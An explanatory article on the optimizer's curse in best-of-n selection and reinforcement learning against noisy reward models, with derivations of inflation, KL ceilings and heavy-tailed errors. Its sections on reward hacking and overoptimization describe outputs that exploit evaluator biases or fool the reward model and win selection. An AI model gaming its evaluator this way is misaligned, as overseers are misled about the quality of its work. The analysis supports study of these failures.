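# The optimizer's curse when a noisy learned evaluator selects a model's outputs

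## What is the optimizer's curse, and how does it arise with a learned evaluator?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that occurs when someone estimates the value of several options, with some error in each estimate, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. This happens when people rank investment projects or job candidates by imperfect numbers, and also when a language model writes many answers to a question and a second, imperfect model chooses which one to show.

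Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to the question of why bond prices fall when interest rates rise. A reward model, which is a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer, scores each one out of ten. The scores run from 5.1 to 8.7, and the user receives the answer that scored 8.7. An economist then reads that answer carefully and gives it 7.4. She reads the other 15 as well and finds that the reward model scored some a little too high and others a little too low, with no overall bias across the 16. The chosen answer is still better than most of the others. Its top score is evidence both that the answer is good and that the reward model overrated it.

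Let V be the true quality of an output, U the score the evaluator gives it, and X = U − V the evaluator's error, so a positive X means the score is too high. Let n be the number of candidates. Here n = 16, and the winner has U = 8.7, V = 7.4 and X = 1.3.

### The 2006 result

The name comes from decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of a firm's alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a firm that follows this advice should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the selection itself causes it. They suggested that this may be one reason decision makers grow sceptical of analysts.

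Their simplest example has three options, each worth exactly zero. The analyst's three estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst picks the highest of the three, and the expected maximum of three standard normal draws is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. So the chosen option's estimate is too high by about 0.85 on average. In any units, with three equal options and errors of this kind, the expected disappointment is about 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates, and it rises slowly as the number of options grows.

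The general proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Call the option with the highest score w, for winner, and the option with the highest true quality b, for best. Assume that the scores are unbiased given the true values, so that E[Uᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every option. Then:

1. U_w ≥ U_b, because w has the highest score of all.
2. E[U_b] = V_b, because the true values alone determine which option is b. Nobody picked b for its score, so its score is right on average.
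3. V_b ≥ V_w, because b is the best option there is.

Combining the three gives E[U_w] ≥ V_b ≥ E[V_w], so the winner's expected error, E[X_w], is at least zero. It is strictly above zero whenever a worse option has some chance of winning. The argument does not assume that the errors are normally distributed, independent, or equal in size.

Three options of equal value are the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with unit errors. The figures in the 2006 article were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, replaced them with these:

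| Separation Δ | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The row for Δ = 1 illustrates the proof. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds the *best* option's value by a little over 0.2. A worse option wins about a quarter of the time, which puts the winner's own value a little over 0.3 below the best option's on average. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its own value by an average of 0.54. The article had printed 0.22, which is about the size of the first gap alone. The old numbers still circulate (Ben-Haim's notes reprint the uncorrected page), and they make the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

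The overestimate also depends on the correlation between errors. Take two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the winner is overestimated by half a unit on average. If the errors are always equal, the average overestimate is zero. An error shared by all the candidates cannot affect which one wins, so the useful quantity is the *inflation* of the selected output: its expected error minus the expected error of an output drawn without selection. A reward model that scores every output half a point too high is biased, but this bias adds nothing to the inflation.

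The optimizer's decisions may be sensible even when a naive analyst overestimates their value, as Gelman argues in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026). (He and two colleagues had independently reached much the same result for decision trees in 2007.) When all the candidates are equally hard to judge, the one with the highest score is still the best choice given the scores. Under the theorem, selection can therefore keep improving the output while the score overstates the improvement. *Overoptimization*, where harder selection raises the score but lowers true quality, requires conditions beyond those of the theorem.

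### The auction winner's curse

Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March, two organisation theorists who wrote about it in 1984. It means the difference between the value a decision maker gets and the estimated value. The winner's curse in auctions, which people often confuse with the optimizer's curse, is an even older idea.

In 1971, three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases in the United States, year after year. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever buys it, but each company has to estimate that amount. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. So even if the companies' estimates are right on average, the winners' estimates will tend to be too high. A later paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, formalized the engineers' hypothesis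 and found that it held well beyond oil and gas.

Whether real bidders lose money this way is harder to establish. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) reports that many economists doubted the oil companies' story because it implied that experienced firms kept repeating the same mistake. A simpler explanation was that the companies might be talking about a curse to get rivals to bid less. The laboratory evidence is clearer. In the first experiment, by Bazerman and Samuelson in 1983, MBA students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00. Their average estimate was too low, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

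The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse both arise from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates, but in different situations. In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of the same object, and the winner pays a price that depends on the error. A bidder who understands this can bid lower. In the optimizer's curse, one decision maker estimates the values of many different objects, with no rival and no price, and the harm is a false expectation about the chosen object. Selecting from a language model's 16 answers is a case of the optimizer's curse. Machine learning papers often use "winner's curse" for both, including *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) and several later papers.

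### Evaluators, and how a model's outputs come under selection

An *evaluator* is whatever assigns the scores, such as a human rater, a test suite for a program, a language model instructed to grade, or a reward model. Developers usually train a reward model on pairwise preferences. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of such proxies that questions like "how helpful is this response?" need careful human checking every time, while a model that predicts the verdict takes far less effort to use.

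The *base policy* is the language model before any selection or training against the evaluator. More exactly, it is the model's probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The bond example used best-of-16. The method is crude but works well. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, choosing the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, and even best-of-4 gave a significant gain in human preference.

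*Reinforcement learning* against a score changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This repeats, often for thousands of steps. Because selection happens during training, the trained model needs to write only one answer per request, whereas best-of-n has to generate and score several each time.

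To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers need a common measure of *optimization pressure*, or how strongly a procedure selects for score. Within best-of-n, the number n is enough. For reinforcement learning, the usual measure is the *KL divergence* from the base policy, which captures how far the distribution of answers has moved. If p is the new distribution and q the old, it is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y drawn from p. It is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose someone keeps drawing answers from the base policy until one scores in its top sixteenth. The divergence of that procedure is log 16, or 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 has a lower divergence because its winner need not be in the top sixteenth. The formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. Because this grows only logarithmically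 with n, OpenAI estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, a distance that reinforcement learning routinely covers. OpenAI also warns that "not all nats are equal", since two procedures at the same divergence can differ in how much quality they gain.

### Why a learned evaluator's error repeats

Smith and Winkler had in mind something like a $50,000 consulting study. If the firm commissioned a second study from other consultants, averaging the two would cancel part of the first one's error. Scoring an answer again with the same reward model would not reduce the error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the standard formulation of a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The 8.7 answer would therefore score 8.7 every time, with the same error.

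Some evaluators' errors are partly random. A language model acting as a judge may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Averaging repeated scores reduces only this random part of the error. If the error has a variance of 1.0, with 0.8 from error that repeats on every run and 0.2 from error that varies independently between runs, the average of ten runs still has an error variance of 0.82.

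If the evaluator's error is fixed, the randomness comes from the draw of candidates. Yu and colleagues note that reward models are known to favour certain formatting. Suppose a reward model has no noise and judges content perfectly, but adds a full point for bullet points, which the base policy uses in a quarter of its answers. Suppose also that all the answers are equally good. A randomly drawn answer then has an expected error of 0.25. Among 16 answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one has bullet points, and such an answer wins whenever it is present. The winner's expected error is therefore 0.99, an inflation of 0.74 over a random draw.

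The theorem still holds when we average over draws of answers instead of repeated measurements. The condition on the scores is now that the evaluator's average error is the same at every level of true quality, and the inflation is then at least zero by the same three steps. Real evaluators may not meet this condition. An evaluator that scored cautiously, by giving each answer the average quality of all answers that look like it, would show no curse on the base policy's outputs. Bayesian corrections build on this fact.

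Work on reinforcement learning confirms that errors can produce the optimizer's curse without any randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) studied a method in which a program estimates the value of each available action and builds its training targets from the highest estimate. One demonstration used ten actions with identical true values and estimated each action's value by fitting a curve through exact, noise-free samples, with a different set of sample points for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. The paper also proves a bound that doesn't involve probability. If n options have equal true values, and the errors sum to zero with an average square of C > 0, then the largest error is at least √(C/(n − 1)). With three options and C = 1, that is 0.71. The bound shrinks as n grows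 only because it covers the most lopsided case, in which one option is badly underrated and all the rest are slightly overrated. More typically, the error in the highest estimate grows with n.

A fixed set of test questions can also act as an evaluator with a repeating error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Exposing the gap required different questions, because asking the same ones again would have repeated the error.

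Developers can easily miss this kind of error because they usually check a reward model on ordinary outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on typical answers from the base policy and still be inaccurate on the typical winner of best-of-n. The winners over-represent answers that the reward model overrates.

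The curse can arise even if the model that writes the answers isn't aiming for a high score and has no information about the evaluator. Researchers often call the problem reward hacking, and Yu and colleagues write of responses that "exploit" imperfections in the reward model, which can sound deliberate. But in their best-of-n experiments, the same Llama model wrote every answer, whether the reward model chose among a few or among 512, and nobody trained it against the score. In the bullet-point example, the base policy uses bullet points a quarter of the time both before and after selection. Reinforcement learning does change the model, making it write bullet points more often because the algorithm reinforces them, but that too can happen without any aim of deceiving the evaluator.

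## How much of a winning score is error, and how does that grow with the number of candidates?

Smith and Winkler's theorem gives the direction of the winner's expected error but not its size. The size depends on how much true quality varies between candidates, how much the evaluator's error varies, and how many candidates there are. The simplest model that gives numbers is Gaussian, with V and X independent and normally distributed. Let V be quality relative to the base policy's average, and assume the evaluator has no overall bias. Then V, X and U = V + X all have mean zero, and Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X).

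### What a single score is worth

Suppose an answer scores u. Its expected true quality is ρu, where ρ = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) is the evaluator's reliability. To see why, write V = ρU + R, where R is whatever is left over. The covariance of R with U is Var(V) − ρVar(U), which is zero by the definition of ρ. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so R still averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore:

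E[V | U = u] = ρu and E[X | U = u] = (1 − ρ)u.

The answer about bond prices scored 8.7. If scores for this question average 6.9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reliability is 0.5, we should expect half of the answer's 1.8-point lead over the average to be real, which puts its true quality at about 7.8. The economist gave it 7.4. That 0.4-point gap is unremarkable, because the true quality of answers that score 8.7 has a standard deviation of 0.5.

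Reliability is also the square of the correlation between score and true quality, so a correlation of 0.7 means a reliability of about 0.5, and a correlation of 0.45 means about 0.2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same shrinkage formula under the name "regressional Goodhart". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the regressional kind comes from noise in the measure. The formula is exact when quality and error are both normally distributed, and approximately right when quality is normal and the error is always small, whatever its distribution. Gao and colleagues interpret it to mean that selection acts partly on quality and partly on noise, in proportion to their variances.

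### From one score to the best of n

Let k(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All n draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. The maximum therefore has density nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, and k(n) is the mean of that density, ∫ z nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz, taken over all real z. For n = 3 this gives 0.85, the value in Smith and Winkler's example. For larger n, a computer can evaluate the integral.

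The scores of n independent candidates are n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation sd(U), so the winner's expected score is sd(U) × k(n). The shrinkage formula applies to the winner just as it does to any other answer. Once we know an answer's score, the fact that it won adds no information about its quality, because the other scores depend only on the other answers' qualities and errors. So the winner's expected score divides into two parts:

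- quality gain: E[V_w] = ρ × sd(U) × k(n)
- inflation: E[X_w] = (1 − ρ) × sd(U) × k(n)

Error makes up a share 1 − ρ of the winner's lead, where ρ is the evaluator's reliability, regardless of the number of candidates. With a reliability of 0.5, half of the lead is error whether the winner beat 3 other answers or 999.

Animal breeders have long used this relation, which they call the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring inherit a fixed fraction of their parents' advantage in weight. Hu and Tang point out that the optimizer's curse has the same form, and they tested the relation on batches of four rewritten instructions. They picked the best of each batch on a small set of questions, then measured how much of its lead over the batch average remained on other questions. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, depending on the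 setting. Across nine settings and question sets of 8 to 256, the Gaussian model's prediction of the remaining fraction was off by 0.064 on average. The prediction tended to be too high where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, which gives the distribution of quality a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

### The numbers

In this table, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the two evaluators' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2.

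| n | k(n) | Quality gain (error sd 1) | Inflation (error sd 1) | Quality gain (error sd 2) | Inflation (error sd 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

With the noisier evaluator and 16 candidates, the winner's score is 3.95 above average, and only 0.79 of that is real.

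Inflation has no upper limit in this model, but it grows slowly. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 62 times as much computation and less than doubles both columns. Even at 60,000 candidates, k(n) is only about 4.3.

The true quality of the chosen answer also rises on average with n, at every n and for both evaluators, though drawing more candidates may waste computation and leave someone badly over-optimistic about the result. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that if noise of this kind were the only problem, true quality would have to rise whenever the score did. This depends on the error having the tails of a normal distribution. With heavier tails, true quality may not rise with the score.

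Evaluator noise reduces the accuracy of the reported score more than it reduces the quality of the selected output. The quality gain is sd(V) × √ρ × k(n), so it falls only with the square root of reliability. At n = 16, a perfect evaluator would gain 1.77 sd(V). The evaluator with reliability 0.5 keeps 71% of that gain, and the evaluator with reliability 0.2 keeps 45%, even though noise makes up four-fifths of the variance in its scores.

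As with Smith and Winkler's separated options, inflation is smaller when the candidates differ in quality. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 16 candidates of equal quality, the inflation is 1.77. If quality has a standard deviation of 3, the inflation drops to 0.56, because quality now mostly decides which answer wins. In a related study of data analysis, *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) simulated 1,000 noisy estimates, all but one with a true value of zero, and selected the highest. The selected estimate's bias shrank as they raised the one nonzero true value from 1 to 4.

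Researchers often report win rates instead of scores, and these suffer from the curse too. When the winner of best-of-n is compared with one fresh answer from the base policy, the fresh answer is in effect one more draw, with a 1 in n + 1 chance of having the highest score. The evaluator therefore scores the best-of-n answer higher n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when ties are possible. The 94% is the same however noisy the evaluator is, but by true quality the best-of-16 answer would beat the fresh one about 83% of the time with an error standard deviation of 1, and about 72% of the time with 2.

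A pass mark can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. In an example from Hu and Tang, a proposed change makes a system worse by an amount e, the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, and the developers accept the change only if it measures as an improvement. They accept it about one time in six. The average error in those cases is 1.53e, so the change appears to improve the system by about 0.5e.

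### How many nats best-of-n uses

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived from the winner's percentile. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random draw, p is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner of n falls below percentile p only if all n candidates do, which has probability pⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n × pⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile p by n × pⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as probable, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winners, or ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln p]. The winner's ln p averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

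The argument requires that scores never tie. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, each answer has its own score, and the scores have a continuous distribution. A real language model has a finite set of possible answers and may produce some of them repeatedly, so scores can tie. Many papers treated the formula as an equality until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

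Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the formula's value keeps rising, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula is therefore reliable for moderate n when answers are long and varied, because the model is unlikely to write the same one twice, but it is less reliable for short answers. If the highest-scoring answer to a question has a 10% probability under the base policy, best-of-n returns it nearly every time as n grows, and the true divergence levels off at ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A graph that uses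 the formula to place best-of-n would then overstate how much optimization pressure it applied.

### The ceiling on what K nats can gain

Suppose that some procedure moves the distribution of answers by K nats. It could be best-of-n, reinforcement learning or anything else. If scores under the base policy are normal with standard deviation σ, the procedure cannot raise the expected score by more than σ√(2K). The proof takes three steps, here in the form that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give it:

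1. For any function f of the answer, its average under the new distribution is at most K + ln E[e^f], where E is the average under the base policy. This holds because the KL divergence between the new distribution and the base policy reweighted by e^f cannot be negative.
2. Let f = tU for some t > 0. For a normal score with mean zero, ln E[e^(tU)] = t²σ²/2. Dividing by t, the new expected score is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
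3. This is true for every t, so we can choose the t that makes the limit lowest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, and the limit becomes σ√(2K).

The ceiling explains why gains flatten. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, and for best-of-n the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Doubling the gain from 16 candidates would take nearly 3,000 candidates.

The next table shows how close best-of-n comes to the ceiling, in units of σ. The last column is a common approximation to k(n).

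| n | K (nats) | k(n) | √(2K) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the ceiling at these sizes, so no other method could gain much more score for the same divergence. The approximation √(2 ln n) is correct in the limit of large n, but it overstates k(n) by 62% at n = 4, 33% at n = 16 and 15% at n = 1000. Using it to correct a best-of-4 score would therefore subtract far too much.

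Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, object that the square-root ceiling is an upper bound that no method achieves. They derive an exact result for the policy that maximizes expected score minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base policy. The policy's gain in expected score is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This result improves on the ceiling for scores of arbitrary shape, but the two agree in the Gaussian model, where the best policy shifts the whole distribution of scores up by σ²/λ without changing its width. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2λ²) in each direction, so both the exact formula and σ√(2K) give a gain of σ²/λ. The ceiling therefore exceeds the best achievable gain only when scores are not normally distributed. In experiments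 on safety and summarization, they found that best-of-n stayed close to the exact limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of it.

The proof doesn't depend on U being the evaluator's score, so the same limit applies to true quality V and to error X. K nats can raise quality by at most sd(V)√(2K) and error by at most sd(X)√(2K). Selecting on the score cannot reach both limits at once. In the Gaussian model, the best possible selection on the score reaches √ρ of the quality limit and √(1 − ρ) of the error limit. With a reliability ρ of 0.2, these fractions are 0.45 and 0.89.

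Mroueh extends the ceiling to any score with *sub-Gaussian* tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution. σ is then the standard deviation of that normal distribution, which can be much larger than the score's own. Suppose all answers are equally good, but one in a hundred has a feature that adds a point to its score. The standard deviation of this error is 0.10, and multiplying it by √(2K) would give a limit of 0.27 on the inflation of best-of-100. But 63% of batches of 100 contain such an answer, and it wins whenever it is present, so the inflation is 0.62. Mroueh also notes that no better algorithm can exceed the ceiling. Only heavier tails in the base policy's scores can raise it.

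The square root comes from Russo and Zou, who studied analysts who look at many statistics and report the most striking one. They bound the bias of the reported number by σ√(2I), where σ is the scale of the noise and I is the *mutual information* between the noisy estimates and the analyst's choice, which measures how much the estimates influence the choice. If the analyst decides in advance which number to report, I and the bias are both zero. If she picks the highest-scoring of n equally good options, I is ln n. If she picks at random from the top 4 of 16, I is ln 4, so the bound is the same as for the best of 4.

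The KL divergence of best-of-n is lower than the mutual information by (n − 1)/n, which is almost one nat for large n. The mutual information includes everything that went into choosing among the particular candidates drawn. The KL divergence is lower because it measures only the change in the distribution of the final answer, which doesn't reveal the candidates it beat.

Aouad and colleagues show that the amount of training data can also limit the gain in true quality. In their model, each possible answer has its own independent, normally distributed quality, and the evaluator learns only from M pairwise comparisons. The gain is then at most σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is now the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain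 no information about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data term ln(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 nats, which K reaches at about 1,600 candidates in best-of-n. The model understates the possible gain in one respect, because a real reward model can generalize from the answers in its training data to similar ones. The simple Gaussian model overstates the gain by assuming that the evaluator stays equally reliable on every new candidate.

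### Shared errors and near-duplicates

So far we have assumed that the candidates' errors are independent, but answers to the same prompt often share part of their error. For example, a reward model might score every answer on economics too high. Each candidate's error can be written as C + E, where C is the same for all candidates and E is its own. Since C cannot affect which answer wins, only the variance of E belongs in the formulas for quality gain and inflation.

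Treating shared error as independent can greatly misstate both the quality gain and the inflation from selection. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 4, of which 3 is shared by all the candidates. At n = 16, treating all the error as independent gives an expected quality gain of 0.79 and an expected inflation of 3.16. Only the unshared error, with a variance of 1, affects the choice, so both are actually 1.25.

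Developers should therefore measure reliability among answers to the same prompt. In this example, pooling answers to many prompts would give a reliability of 0.2, but the figure that matters for selection is 0.5. Pooling can also overstate reliability, because some prompts are easy and nearly every answer to them is good. Suppose average quality has a variance of 9 across prompts, and among answers to one prompt, quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 4. The pooled reliability is then 10/14, or 0.71, but the reliability within a prompt is only 0.2. The pooled figure is high because the evaluator's scores separate easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between 16 answers to the same prompt.

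Hu and Tang had to separate shared error from error that differed between candidates in their experiments. They measured each rewritten instruction by its improvement over the current one on the same questions, so any luck in the current instruction's score shifted every rewrite's measured improvement equally. The error that differed between rewrites made up only 44% to 60% of the total variance.

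Near-duplicate answers share their quality as well as their error, so they reduce the curse only by reducing the selection. If 16 samples consist of four distinct answers with four copies of each, a reward model gives every copy the same score, and the selection is equivalent to best-of-4. With an error standard deviation of 1, the quality gain falls from 1.25 to 0.73, and the inflation falls by the same amount. If every pair of candidates has scores that correlate at r, the winner's expected lead shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With r = 0.9, 16 candidates give about the same lead as two independent ones.

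A large pool of similar candidates can inflate the winning score only about as much as a few independent ones would. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studied the practice of testing many prompts on a small set of questions and reporting the winner's accuracy. It used three text classification tasks and two small language models. One of its methods was to measure the winner's lead and calculate how many independent candidates would have produced it. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Since k(n) is 0.85 for three independent draws and about 2.5 for 105, a formula using the raw count would predict roughly three times the actual inflation. Prompts written by a language model were the least diverse. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for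 human-written prompts and for paraphrases. These candidates were prompts tested on the same questions, and a model's answers to a single prompt may be more or less alike than these prompts were.

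## When does choosing from more candidates make the chosen output worse?

In the Gaussian model, a larger n always raises the winner's average true quality. Whether this holds for a real evaluator depends on m(u), the average true quality of the base policy's outputs that score u on a given prompt. In the Gaussian model, m(u) = ρu, which always rises with u.

### Quality at a given score

Best-of-n selects by score alone, so it multiplies the probabilities of outputs with the same score by the same factor. The mix of outputs at each score is therefore the same as under the base policy, and their average quality is still m(u). A larger n only moves the winner towards higher scores. If m(u) never falls as u rises, the winner's expected quality cannot fall as n rises. Overoptimization under best-of-n requires a range of scores in which higher-scoring outputs are worse on average.

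That range usually has to be near the top. Let g(p) be the average quality of outputs at percentile p of the scores. The winner's expected quality is ∫ g(p) × n × pⁿ⁻¹ dp, and integrating by parts shows that one more candidate changes it by

∫ g′(p) × pⁿ(1 − p) dp.

The weight pⁿ(1 − p) is never negative and peaks at p = n/(n + 1). So whether the 101st candidate helps or harms depends mainly on how quality changes with score around the 99th percentile. A dip in quality near the median score matters only when n is very small.

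This argument applies to one prompt at a time. Pooling prompts can overstate reliability, and it can also hide the problem, because quality may rise with score across the pool but fall with score among the answers to each prompt.

### An evaluator that one output in a thousand fools

Suppose the evaluator scores ordinary outputs exactly right, so V = U, and their quality has a standard normal distribution. One output in 1,000 is an exception that scores 5 but has a true quality of −2.

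An ordinary output almost never scores above 5, so a fooling output wins whenever the batch contains one. A batch of n outputs contains at least one fooling output with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise the winner is the best of n ordinary outputs, with expected quality k(n). The winner's overall expected quality is therefore 0.999ⁿ × k(n) − 2 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| n | Chance that a fooling output wins | Expected score | Expected quality |
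|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

Quality peaks at about 80 candidates. By 1,000, the winner is slightly worse than a random output, while its score is higher than ever.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether more candidates will do harm. This evaluator would look excellent in ordinary tests. Its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with true quality under the base policy, and a developer who checked 500 random outputs by hand would have a 61% chance of seeing no fooling output. Yet the Gaussian evaluator, with a correlation of only 0.45, improves the winner at every n.

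### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, the outputs that fool the evaluator are bad as well as overrated. But quality can also fall as n grows when the size of the error is independent of quality, if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out how common they must be.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as x grows. Formally, that probability multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. This difference affects how to interpret a high score, because when the sum of two independent variables is very large, usually both are large if they are normal, but only one is extreme if they are heavy-tailed.

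Kwa and colleagues model selection by keeping only outputs that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. They assume the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the remaining outputs rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to the base policy's average, because nearly all of the highest-scoring outputs score high through error and are of ordinary quality. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, but the usual heavy-tailed distributions meet it.)

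For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails. The expected quality of an output is 0 at a score of 0 and about 1.0 at a score of 3, but it then falls to about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20. Roughly one output in a thousand scores above 10.

Heavy-tailed errors alone cannot make the winner worse on average than a random output from the base policy. If the error is independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to score above any threshold. Best-of-n is equivalent to picking a threshold at random and then drawing an output from above it, so its winner is on average at least as good as a random output. Results like the −2.00 in the table require errors that tend to raise the scores of bad outputs relative to good ones.

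### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy tails

Developers often try to limit the damage from evaluator error by penalizing KL divergence from the base policy. A small divergence can raise the score only slightly when scores are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, an arbitrarily small divergence can raise the score by an arbitrarily large amount.

The construction raises the total probability of outputs that score above some high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, because a fraction c/t of outputs now score more than t. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t) × ln((c/t)/T) nats, where T is the base policy's probability of producing an output that scores above t. If the tail of the score distribution is heavy, −ln T grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. If the tail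 is normal, −ln T grows like t², so the divergence rises.

With the Student t error, giving 1% of the probability to outputs that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. Giving 0.1% to outputs that score above 10,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.64 nats. The other 99% or 99.9% of outputs hardly change, so average quality stays close to the base policy's.

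The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that when the penalty is a fixed multiple of the divergence, training may well increase both the score and the divergence, which could still improve quality. They expect more trouble if developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, but they support this with a toy model, not a proof.

### Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

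Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in most cases, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution.

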